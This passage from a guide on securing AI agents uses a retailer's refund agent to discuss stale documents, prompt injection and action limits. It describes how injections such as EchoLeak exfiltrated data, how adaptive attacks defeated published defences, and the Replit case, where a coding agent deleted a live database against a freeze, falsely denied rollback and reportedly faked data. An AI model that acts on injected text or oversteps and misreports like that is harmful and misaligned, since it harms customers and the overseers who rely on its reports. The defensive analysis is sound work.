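| Outdated index | The source has changed but the searchable copy has not | Staff edit the policy at 9 a.m. and the index still holds yesterday's text |
| Several versions | Old and new documents are both in the store | The 60-day and 30-day policies both match the question |
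| Expired evidence | The newest document is no longer valid | A holiday extension of the return window ended in January |
| Stale memory | A note from an earlier conversation is no longer true | The agent's notes list a membership that has lapsed |
| Outdated training knowledge | The facts changed after the model's training | The model fills a gap in the policy with an old rule of consumer law |

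Updating the index every hour keeps it current with the source, but if the source contains two conflicting versions of a document, each update will copy both. Retrieval is the usual remedy for outdated training knowledge, but it can also cause a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right from training alone.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested how outdated documents affect models' answers, using 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official sources had replaced one answer with another. It counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents. In one experiment, a single outdated document changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the model to follow the documents, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. More capable models were also affected,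 with one outdated document overturning 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

This creates a dilemma for companies, which often tell their agents to answer only from retrieved text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows the benefit of that instruction. Given three true but off-topic passages, the tested model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer most of the questions from its training. But the instruction also makes an agent repeat an outdated policy. The retailer should probably keep the instruction, because its policy isn't in the model's training anyway, and focus on keeping the documents current.

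A publication date is not enough to stop models from relying on superseded documents. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was either still valid or superseded. Dates alone had little effect. When the text stated when the rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. These are older models, and newer ones may handle dates better, but adding "valid until 31 May" to a passage takes little effort.

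An agent's memory is harder to keep current because nobody edits it deliberately. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice when new information implies, but does not state, that an old note is obsolete. For example, a customer who writes about the view from their new flat has probably changed address, even if the email doesn't mention an address.

Conclusions drawn from an outdated note also need updating. *PACMI* (2026) tests this with 100 cases in which a second memory depends on a first and a third depends on the second. Suppose the refund agent notes that a customer is a premium member, concludes that the customer gets free return postage, and records a plan to repay $8. When the membership lapses, deleting the first note leaves the other two in place. The agent therefore needs a record of which notes depend on which, or a rule to look up the membership again before paying.

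### Controls on freshness

The most useful control is metadata on each document: its version, its owner, and the dates on which it starts and stops applying. Software can then remove invalid documents before the search. This control is deterministic, unlike asking the model to choose between documents. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests the second approach by giving the model dated, conflicting documents and telling it to use the latest value that still holds. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction is a weak safeguard by itself.

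The right document is sometimes an older one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark with 60 company-policy topics in four versions each. Some questions are about the current rule, some are about the rule on a past date, and some involve a recent chat message that contradicts the official policy. The retailer faces all three cases. A customer who bought a kettle under the 60-day policy may still be entitled to 60 days, so the filter should use the purchase date and the document store must keep the old version. A colleague's message about "the new 14-day rule" should not override the policy.

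Ranking newer documents higher is a less strict alternative to filtering by date. Ahmed and colleagues tried it on sets of one current and two outdated documents, and it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Without dates the gain was small, and wrong dates could favour the outdated text. Wrong dates would also make a date filter fail, so someone has to be responsible for entering the dates.

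Re-indexing on change means that saving a document triggers an update of the index at once, including the removal of deleted passages. For facts that change by the minute, the agent should skip the index and query the live system. The retailer could set an age limit for each type of data:

| Information | Maximum age | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Order status, stock, refunds already paid | None | Live lookup for every email |
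| Returns policy | A few minutes | Re-indexing on change, with validity dates |
| Product manuals | One week | Scheduled re-indexing |
| Notes on a customer | 30 days | Automatic deletion, and a live lookup before any payment |

These limits are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how often each fact changes and how serious a mistake would be. The agent also needs a rule for what to do when it cannot meet a limit. If the order system is down, for example, the agent should tell the customer that a reply will take longer instead of using yesterday's record.

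### A policy change between updates

The retailer can estimate how many answers a slow index might affect. The refund agent gets about 333 emails a day. If 30% of them, or about 100, concern returns and arrive evenly through the day, and the policy changes 15 hours before the next index update, then about 62 answers (100 × 15/24) may use the old rule.

Most of the 62 answers might still be right. If the return window shrinks from 60 days to 30, the old and new rules differ only for items bought 31 to 60 days ago. If those items make up a tenth of the emails about returns, about six customers get a wrong answer, and each could have a written promise of a refund that the policy no longer allows.

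If the index is updated daily, a policy change made at a random time is missing from it for 12 hours on average, which affects about 50 answers. Hourly updates reduce this to about two. Re-indexing after each change, with a five-minute delay, reduces it to one answer for every three changes, so most of the benefit comes from moving from daily to hourly updates.

Validity dates can remove the gap when a change is planned. The retailer can index the new policy a week early with a start date, and the filter will switch versions on that date. If the agent's logs record which version each reply used, staff can find and write to the customers affected by an unplanned change.

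### Cyber Sierra's document graph

Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires, ran into two of these problems during development. According to IMDA, the agent gave inaccurate answers when the document store held several versions of a document, some of them expired. It also made errors when it reused an old questionnaire whose answers relied on documents that had since expired.

The second, easily overlooked problem is that an answer can become outdated when something it refers to expires. For example, an answer in last year's questionnaire might state that a client's data centre has a security certificate, but that certificate expired in March. The answer could still be retrieved because it seems to match this year's question closely. A filter on the questionnaire's metadata would let it through because the questionnaire has no expiry date.

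Cyber Sierra tried to solve this with software rather than instructions to the agent. It organised the sources into a graph that records how internal documents, policies and certifications relate to one another, with metadata such as topic, location, version and expiry date. Software uses the graph to select only relevant and current documents, so the agent does not have to judge which ones have expired. If an old answer were linked to its certificate, the same software could exclude both when the certificate expires, much as *PACMI* is meant to do for an agent's memories.

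IMDA calls the selection deterministic but gives no error rates from before and after the change. The method relies on people to record the links and dates correctly. If the graph excludes an expired certificate and nobody has uploaded its replacement, the agent has no evidence left for that question and should decline to answer.

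## Prompt injection: exposure and defences

A document can be current, accurate and open to the user and still cause harm if it contains a prompt injection.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Most business software keeps commands and data separate. If a database receives a search command and a customer's name separately, it doesn't run the name as a command. Websites that pasted the two together were open to SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection is named after.

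A language model has no such separation. The refund agent's model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's words in one input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI systems, explains that current agents generally have to work this way. Labels can mark where each part starts, but they are also text in the same input. Training makes the model likely to prioritise the retailer's instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

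The retailer can't fix this by telling the model to ignore all requests in emails, because the agent's job is to handle them. A customer who asks for the money on a different card and a fraudster who claims that a manager has waived the checks both write ordinary sentences about a refund.

A successful attack may also be hard to notice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to see only an agent's final reply, which can look normal even when the agent has done something harmful. At the retailer, an injected email could lead the agent to issue a $400 refund and send a polite message about delivery times. The log would record the refund, but somebody would have to check the log to find it.

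### Three conditions for exposure

An agent is most exposed when it reads text that outsiders can write, has access to private data, and can send data out or change something. The refund agent meets all three conditions. Meta's 2025 rule of thumb, the "Agents Rule of Two", is that an agent without human supervision should meet at most two of them in one session. IMDA also covers these conditions, but as separate risk factors.

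| Condition | In the refund agent | A way to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Customers' emails, and any delivery notes from couriers | Reduce each email to a short form before the agent reads it |
| Private data | Names, addresses and orders of all customers | Let the order lookup return only the sender's own orders |
| Sending or changing | Replies and refunds | Cap refunds and send replies only to the address on the order |

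A data leak needs untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send that data out. For example, an attacker emails the agent, the agent looks up someone else's order, and its reply gives the attacker that person's address. If the lookup returns only the sender's own orders, this leak is impossible even if the email misleads the model.

An attacker needs only two of the conditions to steal money, because they can obtain an undeserved refund without seeing anyone else's data. Restricting the order lookup would therefore do little to prevent refund fraud, and the retailer would need a separate control on payments.

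Exposure can also change without any change to the model. An agent that answers employees' questions from pages that only the HR department can edit reads little untrusted text. If the company adds web search, the agent also starts reading text that anyone can write.

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that IMDA describes, took this into account when it built its first agent for outsiders. Its internal agents have access to as much company information as possible, but the public agent has its own memory with selected data. Employees also vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. Vetting is a strong defence for a small demonstration, but having staff check 10,000 emails a month for signs of attack would remove much of the retailer's reason for using an agent. Stability expects to drop the vetting as the agent improves.

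### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats, so it could read both private data and text from strangers.

An attacker only had to email an employee, who did not need to open the email or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval could place the email in the model's input next to confidential material. The email's text could then cause Copilot to include some of that material in its answer, in a form that made the employee's software send it to an outside server.

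Microsoft had several defences, including a classifier meant to detect injections and restrictions on outside links, but Aim Labs found a way around each of them. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is good evidence that such a leak was possible in a widely used product, but nobody is known to have used it to steal data. Software that blocked every automatic outside request triggered by Copilot's answers would have prevented the leak, even if the injection had completely misled the model.

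### Defences that rely on the model or a reviewer

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the input to help the model distinguish trusted text from outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model is more likely to follow it. Both techniques take a few minutes to set up, but they work only if the model responds to them as intended.

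A model's developer can also train it to resist injections. The retailer cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can choose one that resists well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that training against a fixed set of attacks fails on new ones, as it did in image recognition. They argue that only training that keeps generating new attacks has produced meaningful robustness. OpenAI now uses a version of this approach. It trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

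A classifier is a separate model that screens text before the agent reads it or checks the agent's output. It is easy to add to an existing agent. However, many injections look like ordinary business messages, so a stricter classifier also blocks more genuine ones. As with hallucinations, most flags would be false alarms because attacks are rare. If ten of the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails contained an injection, a classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag nine attacks and about 100 genuine emails. Keyword filters are weaker still, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, because an attacker can express the same meaning in other words.

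Some detectors look at the agent's behaviour instead. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text. The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls.

When risky calls require approval, software holds a payment or message until a person accepts it, so the model no longer makes the decision. However, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Approvals that cover future actions are particularly risky. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy therefore asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved similar commands.

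### A design that keeps emails away from the tools

The remaining defences assume that injections will sometimes mislead the model, so they limit what the agent can do afterwards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take the strict position that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

One of their six designs, which they credit to the programmer Simon Willison, uses two models. The main model can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The refund agent could use the design like this:

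1. An email arrives. Ordinary software stores the text and notifies the main model that a customer has written, without showing it the message.
2. The main model requests two facts, the order number and the reason for the return.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and supplies them. It has to choose the reason from a fixed list: damaged, wrong item, unwanted or other.
4. Ordinary software rejects any order number that does not belong to the sender and any reason that is not on the list.
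5. The main model receives the two values, looks up the order and the policy, and requests a refund if the policy allows one.
6. Software sends a standard reply with the amount and date filled in.

The email might contain an instruction to look up another customer's address, or a false claim that a manager has approved $900. The quarantined model may well be misled, but the software passes only a valid order number and one of four reasons to the main model. The attacker's sentences never reach the main model, so the attacker cannot use them to choose a tool, an amount or a recipient.

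An attacker could still make the quarantined model report a working kettle as damaged. A dishonest customer could make the same false claim by ticking a box on a web form, so the remaining risk is ordinary refund fraud, which the retailer has to deal with anyway.

However, the agent can no longer handle anything that does not fit the form, such as an exchange for one item and a refund for another, or a promise that a shop assistant made. Those emails go to staff under "other". If they make up 15% of the total, staff have to answer 1,500 a month. The standard replies will also seem cold to some customers. The retailer could let the quarantined model write personal replies, but an attacker might then use an injection to obtain a written promise like the one in the Air Canada case.

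Another version allows more tasks by letting the main model use text it cannot read. The quarantined model's output goes into a named slot, such as "delivery address", and the main model refers only to the name. Ordinary software inserts the contents when it runs the tool. The contents may still be false or malicious.

The other five designs draw the line in different places.

| Design | How it limits untrusted text | What an attacker may still do |
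|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | Cause the wrong choice from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a simple value, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
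| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, and software then runs it on the outside data | Change the content that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message from the input once the action is chosen | Influence that choice of action |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation for a customer-service chatbot. Both suit an agent with a narrow job. A general assistant that must do whatever its user asks is much harder to protect this way, and the researchers doubt that such agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

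These protections also depend on the checks being done by ordinary code rather than by a model. In Knovel's test of City Developments' agent, a model decided which type of data a question concerned, and testers could get around the access rules through the wording of their prompts. The retailer would reintroduce the same weakness if it let the quarantined model decide whether an order belonged to the sender.

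### What the frameworks recommend

The frameworks differ in how much they leave to the model.

| Framework | Defences against injection |
|---|---|
| IMDA | Access limits in software, a list of permitted tool servers, fixed message formats between agents, human approval |
| ARC | For malicious websites: structured search results, a filter for injected instructions, trusted domains |
| OWASP, both lists | Clear instructions, labels on outside content, filters, least privilege, human approval, testing with attacks |
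| Google's principles | Software limits on the agent's powers, combined with trained resistance and classifiers |
| NIST profile | Testing the system with injection attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and OCC | General security and risk controls |
| EU AI Act, deployers' duties | None specific to injection |

OWASP covers the widest range of defences, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA gives the clearest order of priority. It prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt, and recommends extra monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. Its advice on fixed message formats addresses the risk that one agent will pass injected instructions to the next in free text, a risk the other frameworks treat less directly.

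In ARC, Khoo and colleagues tie the risk of prompt injection through websites to an agent's ability to search the internet. That makes the controls easy to look up, but the team behind an agent that never searches the internet, such as the refund agent, could overlook injections in emails.

None of the frameworks sets a maximum success rate for attacks, and there was still little evidence for individual defences when most of the frameworks were published. As late as January 2026, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies and researchers how mature the available controls were in research and in practice.

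### From fixed tests to attackers who adapt

Early tests made prompt injection look manageable. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office work, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and adding a detector reduced this to 8%. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks.

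In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent that used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. Its staff and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The strongest earlier attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Because the model was the same, the 11% rate mostly reflected the age of the earlier attacks.

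Testing against a fixed set of published attacks makes defences look stronger than they are, because developers can train a model on those attacks or adjust a filter until it stops them. A real attacker can study the defence and try a different attack. Fixed tests also usually count only one attempt per case, but attackers can retry. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

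That increase is smaller than it would be if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, because then at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. Attacks on some tasks must have failed nearly every time, so the average combines easy targets with hard ones. The attacks also vary in severity. CAISI found that stealing large amounts of data worked less often than most attacks, but it would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

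Nasr and colleagues applied the same lesson to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, choosing an attack method to suit each defence and using a lot of computing power. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The table shows the results for several injection defences.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
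| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompt defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. In a contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario in the comparison, while an automated method succeeded in 69%.

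The test conditions were harsh. For example, the automated attacks on classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a fraudster emailing the retailer would not normally see. The tests also differed between defences, so the table is not a ranking of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that combining several did not solve the problem.

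None of the 12 defences isolated untrusted text from the choice of actions, so these results are not evidence against designs that do. The best-known working example is CaMeL, in which a model writes a program before any outside data arrives. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

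### Public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest in which many people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 models, both directly and through outside content. The paper reports that Claude models were the most robust.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments. It covered only indirect injection. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

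The attacks succeeded at least once against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the refund agent does (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

Even when few attempts succeed, an agent can be vulnerable in many scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

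A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Scores on a test of difficult science questions had only a weak, statistically insignificant relation to attack success rates, and two models with similar scores had rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests as a way for companies to compare models they might use.

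Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weaker ones. Those that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the tested attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a vulnerable open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A retailer using a cheap model therefore has to worry about attacks developed against expensive ones.

Attackers in the contest could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a stranger emailing the retailer would have to guess. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. The rates describe how these models performed in the contest and are weak evidence of how often real attacks occur.

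### The latest figures

Developers now publish injection results in their models' system cards. The figures below come from press reports on three cards from 2026.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-operating agent, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same agent, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
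| GPT-5.6, three versions | Direct attacks (one version only) | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Indirect attacks | 2.9% to 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.6 results that VentureBeat reported in February vary widely by setting. A company that read only the coding figure would badly misjudge the risk of letting the same model operate a screen. The GPT-5.6 results show a similar gap between direct injection, where users themselves try to override the rules, and indirect injection, where instructions are hidden in emails or web pages. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the refund agent.

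Models have quickly become more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate in the Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic describes injection resistance as the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for these September models, reports a further improvement. But developers choose their own tests and safeguards, so rates from OpenAI and Anthropic are not directly comparable.

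Cheaper models are often much more vulnerable to prompt injection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in technical documents that a model uses to write compliance records. On average, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o and 83.8% to 89.7% against three small open models. Four kinds of attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded at most 5% of the time, so another kind must have succeeded far more often to raise the average to 10.7%.

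The strongest recent evidence that prompt injection remains unsolved comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026). The team observed that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then tested a more capable automated attacker on four Gemini models and several open models in 100 simulated scenarios. It reliably misled even models that had seemed robust, and it performed better when it ran on a stronger model. A company's protection can therefore weaken as attackers get better models, even if its own agent stays the same.

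Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini without the protections that Google adds outside the model, so finished products may do better. The simulated attacker tried to trigger a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording a health measurement during a task about tutoring. A model might refuse an obviously harmful action more often, but the refund agent's harmful action is a refund, which looks exactly like its normal work.

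Contests are also testing agents that more closely resemble real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times this year and is running a three-week bounty on agents as companies deploy them.

### What a 0.5% success rate means for the retailer

If the refund agent's model resists injections as well as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the contest, each injection has a 0.5% chance of working. At ten injected emails a month, the retailer can expect one success every 20 months.

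The risk is higher if one fraudster keeps trying. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 different attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the attempts were independent. They would not be fully independent, and the Opus 4.6 results suggest that the true figure would be lower. In those results, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt. Independent attempts at that rate would have a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 tries, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200.

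An attack that works once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. If a fraudster finds an attack that makes a retailer's agent issue a $90 refund and sends it from 100 accounts, 50 successes would cost the retailer $4,500. A daily limit on the total the agent can refund to new accounts would cap that loss, whichever model the retailer uses.

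## Limits on what an agent may do

A daily cap on refunds is one part of an agent's decision boundary. A company draws this boundary by listing the actions the agent could take and using its risk assessment to decide who may take each one. It also needs something outside the model that can block forbidden actions. The table shows one possible boundary for the refund agent.

| Action | Who decides | What enforces it |
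|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Agent | The order tool returns only the sender's orders |
| Refund up to a set amount | Agent | The payment software checks the amount and the order |
| Refund more than that | Staff | The payment software holds the refund until someone accepts it |
| Send the money to a different card | Staff | The agent's refund tool has no field for a card number |
| Change prices or delete records | Closed to the agent | The agent's account lacks the permission |

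### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to live systems, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without approval. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

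The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent fabricated data to hide the error. The entry also calls the loss permanent, which conflicts with Lemkin's account. Most of what is known comes from his posts.

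The freeze did not work as a limit because the agent could still delete records from the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separate databases would probably have prevented the deletion whatever the model produced, because an agent connected only to a development copy cannot delete live records.

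### Deterministic and model-based limits

IMDA prefers deterministic limits to instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions, because a model may ignore its prompt and because different users write different prompts. A rule in the system applies to everyone. If five teams at the retailer each set up an agent, one may forget to mention the refund limit, but a cap in the payment software covers all five.

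The exception is harms that are hard to define with fixed rules. IMDA's example is harmful content, which takes so many forms that a model may be the best way to detect it. At the retailer, ordinary code can check whether a refund exceeds $500, but no list of banned words will reliably identify an insulting reply. A useful test is whether someone could write the rule using facts the software already has, such as the amount, the order date or the card used for payment.

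The 2026 paper *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a common way to enforce such rules: a reference monitor, which is a program that intercepts each action before it reaches a tool. The monitor applies the rules to the details of the action, the caller's authenticated identity and a record of what has happened so far. If the rules allow the action, the monitor releases it. Otherwise, it blocks the action and sends the agent a reason. For example, if the model requests a $900 refund on a $45 kettle, the monitor blocks the request, and the model can then request $45.

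Vendors now sell such checks as part of their platforms. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* describes controls at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Checking the tool call is the most direct way to stop a payment, but a check that has to recognise a suspicious request relies on a model at any of these points. Microsoft's description of its own product includes no measurements.

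### Tools, permissions and money

IMDA illustrates least privilege with a coding assistant that may not need web search if it already has the latest software documentation.

Models are not good at choosing the narrower tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%, but even these models used broader tools more often after temporary errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Prompts urging restraint helped only a little once tools began to fail. *FORTIS* (2026) also found this tendency across model families. Removing a broad tool is therefore safer than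 telling the agent to avoid it.

Separating read access from write access is often the simplest restriction. The refund agent needs to read orders, but it needs write access only for refunds, replies and log entries. If the order tool can also edit orders, the retailer should replace it with one that only looks them up. Read-only access prevents the agent from damaging the records but not from leaking them.

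Spending caps limit losses when the agent has a good reason to pay but pays wrongly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models completed 79 of the tasks without a payment or budget error, but nine fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of these cases. Ordinary code can catch both by comparing each payment with past payments and a price list. The refund software could also reject a second refund for the same item.

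The retailer needs a cap on the daily total as well as on each refund. If the agent normally pays about 100 refunds of $50 a day, or $5,000, a daily cap of $7,500 leaves room for a busy day. The cap also stops payments at $7,500 if a policy document is faulty or an attack succeeds.

A fixed procedure restricts the sequence of the agent's steps. IMDA considers it more robust to build this sequence into the workflow than to describe it in the prompt. For example, the payment software could block any refund unless the log records that the agent has looked up the customer's order and the current policy. This works well for routine returns, but a customer with an unusual problem may need steps that nobody planned.

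For riskier work, such as running code, IMDA suggests an isolated environment with limited network and data access. A coding agent could then work on a copy of the retailer's website with invented customer records. It could still write bad code, so someone has to check the result before it goes live.

### Identity, borrowed authority and shutdown

These limits are hard to apply if several agents share one login. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that is tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent and that other systems can verify cryptographically. A central register should list all agents and their permissions, so that the company can remove agents it no longer uses. Permissions should expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and an agent should not be able to pass them on.

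An agent that acts for a person should generally have no more authority than that person. Suppose a shop employee may refund up to $200 but asks an agent to refund $450. If the payment software checks only the agent's limit of $500, the employee can exceed the limit the retailer set for them. The software should apply the lower of the two limits and record who made the request.

Limiting an agent's permissions is hard because many existing systems grant fixed permissions to a single user. IMDA says these systems work poorly for agents that serve several people with different rights, or that create other agents to help them. New standards are in development. Until they mature, the retailer could give each agent one narrow role and forbid it to create other agents.

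A company also needs a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The agent may not obey a message telling it to stop, so the company should be able to disable its account in the payment, order and email systems. Giving the agent a separate identity makes this practical, since disabling a shared login might also stop the website's checkout. The retailer should also cancel queued refunds, because those may go through after the agent has stopped.

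Staff would then have to answer about 330 emails a day, which might make a manager reluctant to use the switch. A less drastic setting could block only payments and let the agent keep drafting replies for staff to check.

### Effects on unsafe actions and completed tasks

Experiments in 2026 suggest that fixed rules greatly reduce forbidden actions, and that their effect on task completion depends on the type of work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to turn written policies into rules, and ordinary software checked each tool call against them before it ran. The agent used a small open model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write a new set of rules for each task, and ordinary software also enforced these.

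| Test | Measure of harm | Harm without and with rules | Tasks completed without and with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Changes that broke policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | Changes that broke policy | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | Successful injections | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% (no attack) |
| Shi and colleagues, four settings | Successful injections | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |

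In the airline test, the agent made a third as many changes with the rules as without them, so part of its safety came from doing less. In retail, it made almost as many changes with the rules as without them. The differences in completed tasks in the first three rows are too small to be statistically reliable, but the rules clearly made the airline agent more consistent over repeated attempts. After a refusal, the agent could often find a permitted way to finish the task.

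Rules reduce an agent's usefulness most when legitimate work resembles an attack. If a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill, a rule against unknown recipients blocks the real payment as well as a fraudulent one. In the other settings that Yu and colleagues tested, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by up to 76 percentage points.

Blocking forbidden actions can also help with failures that produce no error message. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that in 78% of a cheap model's failures on airline tasks, the tool accepted a change that left the database wrong. Four fixed checks raised its share of completed tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many runs. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody repeated that test. The checks added little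 where the tools already enforced the rules.

The largest test, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), replayed 4,371 attacks that people wrote for a public contest. The target was a payment agent built on 14 models. At the levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the agent paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without a fixed check and in none of 69,297 with one. The check still let 25,370 payments through. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that participants in the live contest sometimes convinced the model that a transfer was authorised, but the check still blocked the transfer. Uchibeke's company makes the check, so an independent test would be valuable.

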